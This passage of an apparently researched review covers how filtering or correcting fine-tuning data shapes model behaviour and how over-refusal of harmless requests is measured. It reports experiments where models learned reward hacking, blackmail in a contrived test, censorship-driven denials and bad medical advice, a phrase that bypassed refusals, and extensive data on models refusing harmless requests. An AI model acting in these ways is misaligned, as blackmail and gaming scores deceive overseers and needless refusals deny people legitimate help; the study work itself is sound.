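Standard examinations detected none of this. Epifano gave 17 of the fine-tuned models a multiple-choice test from medical licensing exams, and none scored more than about a third of a point above or below the original model. But in the models trained on the full set of bad advice, the judged quality of written medical answers fell from 93 to 40 or below. Maini and colleagues report that average benchmark scores stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% after their treatments, and take this as evidence that the treatments did not reduce ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks because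 many of their benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests.

Correction also had an advantage in other settings. The advantage was 5.1 points with Google's Gemma 4 12B. It was 14.9 points with risky financial advice instead of medical advice, although the interval ran from 3.4 to 26.4.

Epifano also tried examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The trained model scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the examples did not change the score, while replacing them with honest attempts cut it by 21.0 points. Epifano had set the threshold for success at a cut of 21.3 points, so classed the result as unresolved.

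In the medical and financial experiments, Epifano trained only a very small add-on to a single layer of each model. Full fine-tuning could give different results.

### Why partial deletion does so little

The missing-data formulas explain much of this result. Deleting examples changes the number of examples of a given kind but not the answers in those that remain. The table applies this to Epifano's dataset.

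| Treatment | Medical questions with a bad answer | Whole dataset with a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| Delete a quarter | 100% | 43% |
| Correct a quarter | 75% | 37.5% |
| Delete half | 100% | 33% |
| Correct half | 50% | 25% |

If the developer deletes some of the bad answers, the model sees fewer examples of bad medical advice, but every medical question left in the data is still followed by it. Replacing a bad answer with a correction gives the model an example of a medical question that isn't followed by bad advice.

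The experiment therefore imitates a filter that catches only a quarter or a half of the harmful examples. Epifano notes that other researchers did remove emergent misalignment by deletion, using a filter that caught nearly all the bad examples in a mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat. Their untreated model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting half the dataset at random lowered this to 13.9%. Deleting the same number of examples chosen by a judge model, which caught 97% of the bad advice, lowered it to zero. Correction seems to have its biggest advantage over deletion when the filter misses many harmful examples.

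Researchers can't always find the examples responsible for a behaviour. Attribution methods try to find them by estimating how much each training example contributed to the model's later behaviour. Epifano tested several of these methods by checking whether they could predict the effect of removing groups of examples. The best method's predictions correlated with the true effects at 0.87 for the ten groups used to develop it, but at −0.05 for 20 new groups. Asking a model to pick out the most harmful answers gave better results and cost a few dollars.

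The same problem appeared in a broader study of OLMo 3. Researchers picked seven behaviours that fine-tuning seemed to have taught the model, such as assuring people that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples by their apparent contribution to each behaviour and deleted the top 10% or 25%. Epifano reports that this worked no better than deleting examples at random for six of the seven behaviours.

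Refusal was the main exception, since deleting the examples that seemed responsible for it did make the model refuse less. Refusal returned when the researchers put the refusal examples back, while most of the other behaviours came back even when they trained the model only on coding problems. This is probably because earlier training had already given the model most of the habits of a chat assistant, and almost any fine-tuning brought them out, whereas refusing had to be taught.

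That suggests that removing the refusals would work for a developer who regrets substituting them. It also means that a refusal example teaches refusal even when it is attached to the wrong request.

### Swapping answers and dropping prompts

If deletion fails because the remaining examples still teach the same behavior, replacing the answer to the same prompt should work better. Researchers tested this in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a preliminary report from June 2026. Fine-tuning is a sensible stage for this test at Google because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that Gemini models after fine-tuning alone behave much like the finished models on safety tests, including tests of over-refusal. The company cautions that this may not be true of other model families.

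The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. When a larger Gemini model wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model picked up two of the larger model's peculiarities: it expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. It picked up neither when other companies' models wrote the answers.

They then looked for the prompts that affected each behavior. For confusion about the date, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Training on other models' answers to these prompts, and Gemini's answers to the rest, removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

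As a check, the researchers also swapped answers at random. Confusion about the date declined smoothly as the share of swapped answers grew, so a random swap of 7% would have reduced it only slightly. The targeted swap worked because of which prompts it changed.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the blackmail result with open models. The blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super rose from about 5% to 25.8% after training on 20,000 answers from a Gemma model that nearly always chose blackmail. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts barely changed the rate, which was then 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but using answers from a model that rarely chose blackmail reduced it to 8.7%.

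In another experiment, Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts that the Chinese government censors. The Llama model denied about 35% of such facts, up from about 1%, even after Conmy removed every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China. The classifier flagged only four of 20,000 answers, so deletion barely changed the training data. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers brought the rate down to about 5%. When Qwen answered the same 660 questions instead, the rate rose to 48%.

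When unsafe examples are deleted, the model seems to respond in those cases however the remaining answers suggest. The Google researchers describe related behaviour carrying over. They don't know whether it comes from milder versions of the behaviour that the filter missed, or from the model inferring what sort of assistant would write the other answers.

Swapping answers doesn't work for every trait. A third trait, the model's tendency to express distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The blackmail results were noisy, and almost every change to the data affected them. One change used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or the other models had refused. These prompts made up under 1% of the data, yet blackmail became more common. This suggests that answers to a few requests that models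 tend to refuse can affect behaviour unrelated to refusing, but one noisy result is weak evidence.

### What the new answer has to contain

These experiments leave open whether the content of the new answer matters, or whether any change to the example would have the same effect. Epifano tested this by rewording a tenth of the bad medical answers while keeping the bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 29.6%, no better than the 28.5% with no changes. Correct answers written by a different model lowered it to 25.1%, close to the 24.8% from the main corrections. The improvement therefore probably comes from accuracy rather than new wording alone, though with three runs Epifano couldn't rule out small effects.

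Adding correct answers can help even when they answer different questions from the ones deleted. In one version of the experiment, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. Over six training runs, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.8 points lower than with deletion alone, but 5.1 points higher than with correcting the original examples.

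Epifano took questions about home repair, cycling, pets and the outdoors from public forums and had a model answer them. Replacing the deleted medical examples with these answers lowered the rate to 21.8%, while using the original human answers from the forums lowered it only to 26.3%. Telling the model to write as a careful, honest assistant who avoids harm made no measurable difference. Good answers on unrelated subjects therefore gave much of the protection, but they did little to improve the quality of medical advice.

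Corrections also repair a model that has already learned from bad advice. Epifano took the models that had a 28.5% rate and trained them for another 107 steps. Corrections of the original answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and ordinary conversations lowered it only to 14.9%. Models trained on ordinary conversations also gave about twice as many replies that looked like refusals (139 to 151 out of 1,120) as models trained on corrections (71 to 80). Epifano reports this as an association and doesn't explain it.

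These results don't show what effect refusals would have had. Epifano told the rewriting model to give substantive advice rather than refer the person elsewhere, so the corrections were close to the opposite of a canned refusal. The medical questions were also harmless, so a refusal would have been the wrong replacement for the bad advice.

Refusals might even have scored well on the main measure. The judge would probably have counted "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" as aligned, because it is coherent and gives no bad advice. A model that learned to decline medical questions, and perhaps many others, could therefore have had a very low rate of misaligned answers, but the separate score for medical answers would have exposed the problem.

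### Refusals as the replacement

The closest experiment to a direct test of refusals involves a later stage of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, developers show a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and train it to favour one over the other. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault that DPO introduced into OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family. The model refused a plain request to write false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

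Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, working at the interpretability company Goodfire, ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how much each seemed to encourage this behaviour. Many of the top pairs looked mislabelled because they favoured an answer that complied with a harmful or explicit prompt over one that refused. The researchers deleted the top 30,000 pairs from one model's training data and swapped the labels on those pairs for another model, which often made the refusal the favoured answer.

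Deletion reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping reduced them by 78%. Both treatments used the same pairs, so this is a matched comparison of deletion with something close to refusal substitution. According to Epifano, however, swapping had no such advantage when the researchers treated fewer pairs.

The result is hard to carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. A swapped pair trains the model to favour the refusal and also trains it directly against the harmful answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses only the refusal. The published examples of refusals also gave reasons, such as that mocking people for their appearance is disrespectful, and different models wrote the refusals, so they varied.

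Goodfire reports in its main text that deletion did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, but reports in an appendix that deletion and swapping both increased over-refusal slightly. Swapping also slightly lowered mathematics scores.

An increase in refusals after deletion would be easy to explain, because the deleted pairs had rewarded compliance and the remaining data still contained pairs that rewarded refusal. In one of those, the favoured answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Deleting a pair doesn't teach the model to comply with that request or to refuse it, but it can still shift the balance between compliance and refusal in the remaining data.

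### Does a model need to see harm to refuse it?

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% in the pretraining experiment suggests another argument against deletion. Maini and colleagues explain the rise by saying that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. Earlier studies of toxic language similarly found that models pretrained on less of it are worse at recognising it and harder to train to refuse.

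*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the opposite. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because its models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much that was dangerous. It filtered medical content from the pretraining text in three ways. The first deleted whole documents, the second replaced individual medical tokens with a marker, and the third kept those tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them.

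The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered text, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. The model that had seen the tokens without learning to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model pretrained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

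The researchers think the successful model had an easy task because it only had to tell words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. That shortcut doesn't work for toxic language, because abuse mostly consists of ordinary words. Their results fit this explanation. The advantage disappeared when the medical words stayed visible during pretraining. The filtered models also had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, although they could easily separate medical text from the rest.

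That weakness matters a lot for over-refusal. The test counted refusal as correct for every question about health, even questions about dry lips, so it measured topic avoidance. A developer would want the model to refuse questions about making a pathogen more infectious but answer questions about washing hands. A model that can barely tell one medical subject from another would probably have trouble learning that distinction.

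The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments covered different kinds of harm and measured refusal at different points. One measured it immediately after refusal training, and the other measured how much remained after further training on mathematics.

The 5-point rise may also have occurred because the model was missing ordinary discussion of sensitive subjects, rather than examples of harm. Keeping only pages graded 0 means deleting everything that the classifiers found even slightly harmful, and judging by the audit by Minder and colleagues, many of those pages were probably harmless. Adding back rewritten pages, which discuss such subjects safely, brought the rate well below its starting point. So a model may need to read about harm to refuse harmful requests well, but there is little evidence that it needs to read harmful text.

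### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests all three of canned refusals, deletion and corrections on the same flagged examples. The table shows what each one compared. It includes Kim and Kim's experiments on the wording of refusals, which used the same requests throughout but had no version with those requests deleted.

| Study | Same examples in each version | Deletion | Refusal | Other replacement |
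|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | No | Yes | With reasons | Rewritten pages, moral education |
| Epifano | Yes | Yes | No | Correct answers |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Only where a model happened to refuse | Other models' answers |
| Conmy | Yes | Yes | Not deliberately | Another model's answers |
| Goodfire | Yes | Yes | Existing refusals, favoured over compliance | No |
| Kim and Kim | Yes | No | Stock sentence, with and without reasons | Reasons alone |

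Epifano's design would need only a few changes to fill the gap. Researchers would start from a pretrained model with no safety training, so that old refusals couldn't affect the results. They would mix ordinary examples with examples that a filter had flagged, and train a separate model on each of these versions:

| Version of the flagged examples | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | How much harm the examples do |
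| Deleted | The effect of removing them |
| Deleted, with more ordinary examples added | Whether replacement helps only because it adds data |
| Answered with one canned refusal | The effect of refusal substitution |
| Answered with a refusal and a specific reason | What the reason adds |
| Corrected with a safe, substantive answer | What useful content adds |

The flagged examples should include harmful requests, harmless requests with harmful answers, and harmless examples flagged by mistake, each labeled by type, with the labels hidden from the model. The researchers could then train some models on only one type. Otherwise, a poor result for canned refusals might only mean that the filter had paired many harmless requests with refusals, and a good result might depend on a filter more accurate than any developer has.

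Experiments also need to vary the share of harmful examples that the filter catches. Epifano's results suggest that deletion does poorly when the filter catches a quarter or a half of them, while the experiment on financial advice suggests that it does well near 100%. Refusals could lose much of their advantage over deletion as the share nears 100%, because few harmful answers remain for them to outweigh.

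Differences in length also complicate the comparison, because short refusals may carry much less weight in the loss than full corrections. Researchers could give every answer equal weight, or run the experiment with and without equal weighting.

The tests would have to cover harmful requests, pseudo-harmful prompts and plain questions on the same subjects as the flagged examples. The plain questions are needed because López-Ávila and colleagues found that a model can do well on pseudo-harmful prompts and still avoid a topic. Judges should count refusals separately from good answers. Repeating the tests after a round of harmless training, as Maini and colleagues did, would show which treatment's effects last.

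Three training runs per version wouldn't be enough. With three, the confidence interval for Epifano's main comparison extended almost 6 points either side of the estimate. If the runs varied by the same amount, ten runs per version would narrow that to about 1.7 points either side.

Training the models would be inexpensive. Conmy paid about $30 to train a model with nine billion parameters on 20,000 answers. At that price, ten runs of every version, with filters of three strengths, would cost about $4,800, not including the cost of writing the answers and judging the results.

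## Measured refusal of harmless requests

The experiments so far used over-refusal tests to compare models that differed in their training. Researchers also run these tests on finished models to measure how often they refuse harmless requests. Such a test needs harmless prompts that a model might refuse and a rule for telling a refusal from an answer. Choosing the prompts and the rule involves judgements that can greatly change the result.

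### Three benchmarks

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 of each of ten kinds. One kind uses words that also have an unsafe meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others include figures of speech, questions about violence in video games, and requests for private details of fictional characters. The benchmark also has 200 unsafe prompts, most of them small edits of the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The researchers themselves decided which prompts were harmless.

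They also read every answer, and two of them labelled each one as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal (a mix of refusing and answering). In a typical partial refusal, the model declines to suggest ways of "killing time" at an airport and then suggests some.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated prompt writing to get a much larger set. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories such as privacy and violence, then rewrote each as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models served as judges and voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they flagged one, another model answered it, and the prompt could still enter the benchmark if the judges found the answer safe.

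OR-Bench contains 80,000 of these prompts, such as "What are some legitimate ways to protect my assets from being ..." A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models of the time refused, and a separate set contains 600 harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases in the answers to the full set and having GPT-4 judge the answers to the two smaller sets.

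An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced PHTest in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*. Their algorithm builds a prompt one token at a time, choosing tokens that keep it fluent while making a refusal more likely. They ran it on three small open models, had GPT-4 remove incoherent prompts, and labelled the rest by hand. This gave 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 controversial ones. Some mention harmless things with alarming names, such as a virus scanner, and others contain no alarming words. GPT-4 sorted models' answers to the prompts into the three classes XSTest uses.

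### Early results

In 2023, with its original system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation), the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused another 15.6%. According to Röttger and colleagues, Meta dropped the system prompt after criticism that included an early version of their study.

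Refusals varied greatly by type of prompt. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put a violent word in a safe setting, such as a question about building a weapon in Minecraft. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters. A small Mistral model refused almost nothing, but it also complied with very unsafe requests.

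Cui and colleagues tested 32 models in 2024 and found that those that refused harmful prompts more often usually refused harmless ones more often too. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The table shows how refusal of OR-Bench's hard prompts changed within four model families.

| Family | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
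|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Llama 2 | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 release | 57.4% | 2024 release | 12.7% |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These changes may be smaller than they look. The hard subset consists of prompts that certain models refused, which inflates those models' refusal rates on it. A model not used to select the prompts could refuse fewer of them without being less cautious overall. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of prompts.

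Some of the improvement was real, though. An and colleagues built PHTest without using any Claude model, and Claude 2.1 refused 70% of its harmless prompts, while Claude 3 Opus refused 21%. Larger models in the same family also tended to refuse less. Llama 3.1 refused 27% of the harmless prompts at 8 billion parameters and 6% at 70 billion, although the larger model was less safe.

### Where current models stand

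Developers now publish some of these figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes results for five models. The tests cover 16 subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests through its API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt, and again with the one from claude.ai, its consumer service.

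| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – | 97.09% | – |

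Over-refusal has nearly disappeared on these prompts. But Anthropic ran the tests without the separate filters it places around its deployed models. Those filters are the main difference between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next versions in November, describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable.

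Outside testers encountered those filters when Fable 5 came out in June. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its tests, the system passed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another company, Vals AI, reported that the system refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's own test, without the filters, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different questions and Anthropic's left out the filters. Anthropic also intends the filters to block some research that could be used for harm, so not every refusal was a mistake.

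For OpenAI's newest models, a single refusal rate could mislead for another reason. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, so the model might answer a harmless chemistry question from one user and refuse the same question from another.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison across companies, but it covers a narrow subject. It tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks, each with three versions that differed mainly in the target. The benign version concerned an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. The table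 shows nine of the models.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
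| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0% | 3.0% | 45.3% |

Google's two Gemini models rarely refused benign research requests, but only the larger one reliably refused the openly harmful prompts. The Anthropic and OpenAI models at the top of the table are older than those companies' current models, whose rates may differ.

Figures can be compared within each of these two tables, but not between them, because only models in the same table received the same prompts and much the same scoring. GPT-5.5's 57.9% refusal rate on protein design doesn't mean that it refuses a hundred times as often as a Claude model that refuses 0.5% of general requests. Even two of Anthropic's system cards may report different results for the same model, because the company updates its tests between releases.

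### Does a safer model still refuse more?

A developer can reduce over-refusal in two ways. Making the model less cautious will usually also make it answer more harmful requests, while making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can improve both rates. To separate the two, Weidener and colleagues use a measure called Youden's J, which here is

$$J = \text{share of dual-use prompts refused} - \text{share of benign prompts refused}$$

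A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of both kinds of prompts and scored about 0.04. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall.

The measure counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is doubtful. One of these prompts is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and many antidotes work by binding to a toxin. The 15 openly harmful prompts are a fairer test of safety because the researchers removed any defensive or medical purpose from them.

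On those prompts, models that refuse more openly harmful requests still tend to refuse more benign ones. The rank correlation across all 19 models is about 0.82, calculated from the published rates. But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused nearly all the harmful prompts and under 4% of the benign ones. The correlation therefore reflects how cautious different developers have chosen to be, and doesn't show that a safe model has to refuse harmless requests.

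Harder safety tests may reveal a trade-off between safety and false refusals that plain harmful prompts don't. An and colleagues measured safety with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, and found that no model in 2024 was clearly best at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. Claude 2.1 was the safest but also refused harmless prompts most often. Two of the four jailbreak defences they tested considerably increased false refusals. A model like Grok 4.20 could do well on 15 undisguised harmful requests but much worse against a determined attacker.

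In Anthropic's figures for claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and handled more harmful ones safely. It was as safe as Fable 5 and refused fewer harmless requests, so a newer model can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Through the API, however, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates of both over-refusal and safe responses.

Adding the claude.ai system prompt to Fable 5.1 raised safe handling by 4.86 percentage points and over-refusal by 0.34. If harmful and harmless requests on these subjects were equally common, the prompt would prevent about 14 harmful answers for each extra wrong refusal. If harmless requests were 14 times as common, the prompt would prevent about one. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is, as it does when choosing the share of refusals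 in training data.

Newer models don't always refuse fewer harmless requests. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign protein-design prompts, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. This brought no gain in safety on that benchmark, because both versions already refused every dual-use and openly harmful prompt.

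### Telling a refusal from an answer

Searching answers for typical refusal phrases, as Xue and colleagues did, is fast and takes little compute, but it misclassifies some answers. The list in *Think Before Refusal* includes "I don't" and "an AI language model", which can both appear in helpful answers. The researchers therefore had people review the results. They avoided relying on a model as judge because a model that over-refuses might refuse to judge answers about topics that sound dangerous.

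Phrase searches and model judges usually agree. Cui and colleagues found that a phrase search and GPT-4 differed by 2.4% on sampled answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 1.2% on those from Llama 3 70B. In a test by Weidener and colleagues, a phrase search agreed with a panel of three model judges on 97.3% of 150 prompts. The only disagreements were four hedged refusals that the search missed.

Errors of one or two percentage points are too small to explain the gap between a model that refuses 3% of benign prompts and one that refuses 90%. But they are larger than the differences between Anthropic's recent models, most of which refuse under 1% of harmless requests. Comparing rates that low would require someone to read every apparent refusal.

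How partial refusals are counted affects the results more. Llama 2's refusal rate without its system prompt is 14% if they count as answers and 29.6% if they don't. Counting them as refusals raises the rate on benign prompts from 20.0% to 38.0% across all the models in RefusalBench. The two methods rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997, so a developer can compare models with either method but should be careful about quoting the rate itself.

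Benchmarks define partial refusal differently. In XSTest, it is usually a reply that starts with a refusal and then answers the question, while in RefusalBench it is an answer that hedges and leaves out something important. XSTest counts a reply that only offers an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, as a full refusal, although a more lenient scoring rule might give it some credit.

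A partial refusal can also be too helpful. Fable 5.1's lower safety score on the API came largely from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but gave details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly, and many that it marked as harmful also discouraged drug use. A looser grading rule would have given the same model a higher safety score.

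The settings used to generate answers seem to matter less. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes word choice more varied, Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on the hard prompts fell only from 87.4% to 85.5%. This fits evidence from Kim and Kim's experiments that in many false refusals, the model isn't close to answering.

### Which prompts are really harmless

People disagree about which requests are harmless, and a benchmark that doesn't account for this will count some reasonable refusals as mistakes. An and colleagues labelled a prompt controversial if their reference policies didn't settle whether it was harmful or if there was a real chance that the user meant harm. One of their examples could come from someone trying to make an office more productive or from someone writing malware.

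PHTest labels controversial prompts separately from harmless ones, which clearly changes the measured over-refusal rate. Claude 3 Opus refused 21% of the harmless prompts and 47% of the controversial ones. If all of them had been labeled harmless, its over-refusal rate would have been about 30%. The separate labels also revealed progress that did not show up on XSTest. Anthropic's XSTest results suggested that Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet were no better than Claude 2.1, but on PHTest's harmless prompts, Haiku refused 44% and Sonnet 34%, compared with 70% for Claude 2.1.

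OR-Bench has a more serious problem with its hard subset. In a comparison with human experts, the benchmark's judges mistook 16% of harmful prompts for safe ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before this check, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. They say the starting share was below 10%, so the true figure should be lower. For scale, a rate of 1.8% in a set of 80,000 prompts would mean about 1,450 harmful ones, more than the whole hard subset contains.

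Most harmful prompts that slipped through screening would probably be ones that good models refuse, so choosing prompts that several models refuse would gather them in the hard subset. One OR-Bench prompt asks how to take banned items into a secure area safely and legally for a demonstration, and refusing it is at least understandable. Cui and colleagues also left out Claude 3 Opus as a judge because it was overly conservative and agreed less often with the others, so the benchmark's definition of harmless was bound to suit Claude models less well.

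The instructions given to a judge can also bias the labels. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes another way of generating such prompts. Its instructions tell the judging model that highly trained workers wrote the prompts, that the vast majority are harmless, and that it should not assume harm unless it is absolutely certain. This corrects for a judge that is too quick to assume harm, but it also makes the judge more likely to accept a prompt that other people would dispute.

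### Test prompts and real requests

The benchmarks contain prompts that their makers selected or wrote to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues explain that a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals, so a test made of them would need to be enormous. A benchmark score therefore doesn't measure the share of users' requests that a model refuses. If a model refused 30% of pseudo-harmful prompts, and one harmless request in 500 were pseudo-harmful, the model would wrongly refuse only 0.06% of harmless requests because they seem harmful.

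Real traffic can give a more direct measure. To evaluate Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled users' cybersecurity conversations with two earlier Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The sample may miss users who had stopped asking such questions after earlier refusals.

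Public benchmarks also become less useful with age, because models may be trained on them. The contrastive refinement method described earlier used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts in training. Developers of commercial models could do the same, or could include the prompts by accident when they collect text from the web. By 2024, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of these prompts properly, which might reflect better judgement, exposure to the test during training, or both. Even a model that answers all 250 could still refuse about 1% of similar prompts.

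Some developers avoid the problem by keeping their prompts private. According to Cui and colleagues, developers of recent models such as Llama 3 report results on private tests instead of XSTest. Outsiders can't then check whether the prompts are harmless, or whether the developer trained the model on very similar ones. Weidener and colleagues published their main prompts but withheld the 15 harmful ones. For those, they released only digital fingerprints, which researchers who later obtain the text can use to confirm that it matches.

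An average refusal rate across languages can also hide a problem in one of them. Anthropic tests seven languages but reports one overall rate. If a model refused 2% of harmless requests in Hindi and none in the other six, and each language had the same number of prompts, the overall rate would be under 0.3%. XSTest consists of single English sentences. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals in 16 models, notes that other researchers have adapted XSTest to Hindi and to Singaporean culture.

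Refusals can also depend on the identity a model is told to adopt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* cites earlier work in which researchers told models to adopt a religious identity before judging the emotions in a text. Llama 2 models refused more often for some religions than for others. A benchmark that never varies the identity wouldn't detect this difference.

General tests are even less useful for predicting refusals in specialised work. In RefusalBench, which had benign prompts about ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of those about predicting protein structures but 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. A biologist choosing a model would learn little from its average refusal rate and nothing from a test about fictional characters and video games.

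### Which part of the system refused?

A user cannot tell from a refusal what caused it. It could come from fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning (in which developers train a model on scores given to its answers), the system prompt, or a separate filter that blocks the exchange. A benchmark score combines refusals from all of these sources.

The system prompt's effect is the easiest to isolate. Removing the prompt from Llama 2 cut the combined rate of full and partial refusals from 59.6% to 29.6%, so it accounted for about half of them. Adding instructions can increase refusals. When Cui and colleagues told models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 55 percentage points more of the harmless hard prompts and 35 points more of the harmful ones. Mistral Large did better, refusing about 10 points more of the harmless prompts and 20 points more of the harmful ones.

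Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their protein-design prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The rates of three other models varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points, although none of the three had refused more than 1.3% of prompts at any risk level in the main test. An organisation that adds its own instructions to one of these three models could raise its refusal rate sharply without any training.

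Filters can affect measured refusal rates just as much. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter to block many fewer harmless requests. A benchmark run before and after the change would probably have shown an improvement, even though retraining a separate filter doesn't change the data the language model learned to refuse from.

Weidener and colleagues suspect that filters also explain much of the Claude models' behaviour in their test. Their judges attributed 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals to safety policy, which the team takes as a sign of a few stock refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning. Refusals of the openly harmful prompts came back marked as filtered content, which is direct evidence of filtering. The researchers therefore say their results measure the access path, meaning everything between the user and the answer, and not the model alone.

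Uniform refusals aren't enough to identify a filter, because a model fine-tuned on canned refusals would produce them too. Röttger and colleagues noticed in 2023 that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A developer might have taught the model that sentence through fine-tuning examples, rewarded it in reinforcement learning, or written it into a filter.

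Someone with enough access could separate the causes by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The same model with and without the instructions |
| Separate filter | The same model with the filter on and off |
| Reinforcement learning | Copies of the model saved before and after that stage |
| Fine-tuning examples in general | Copies saved before and after fine-tuning |
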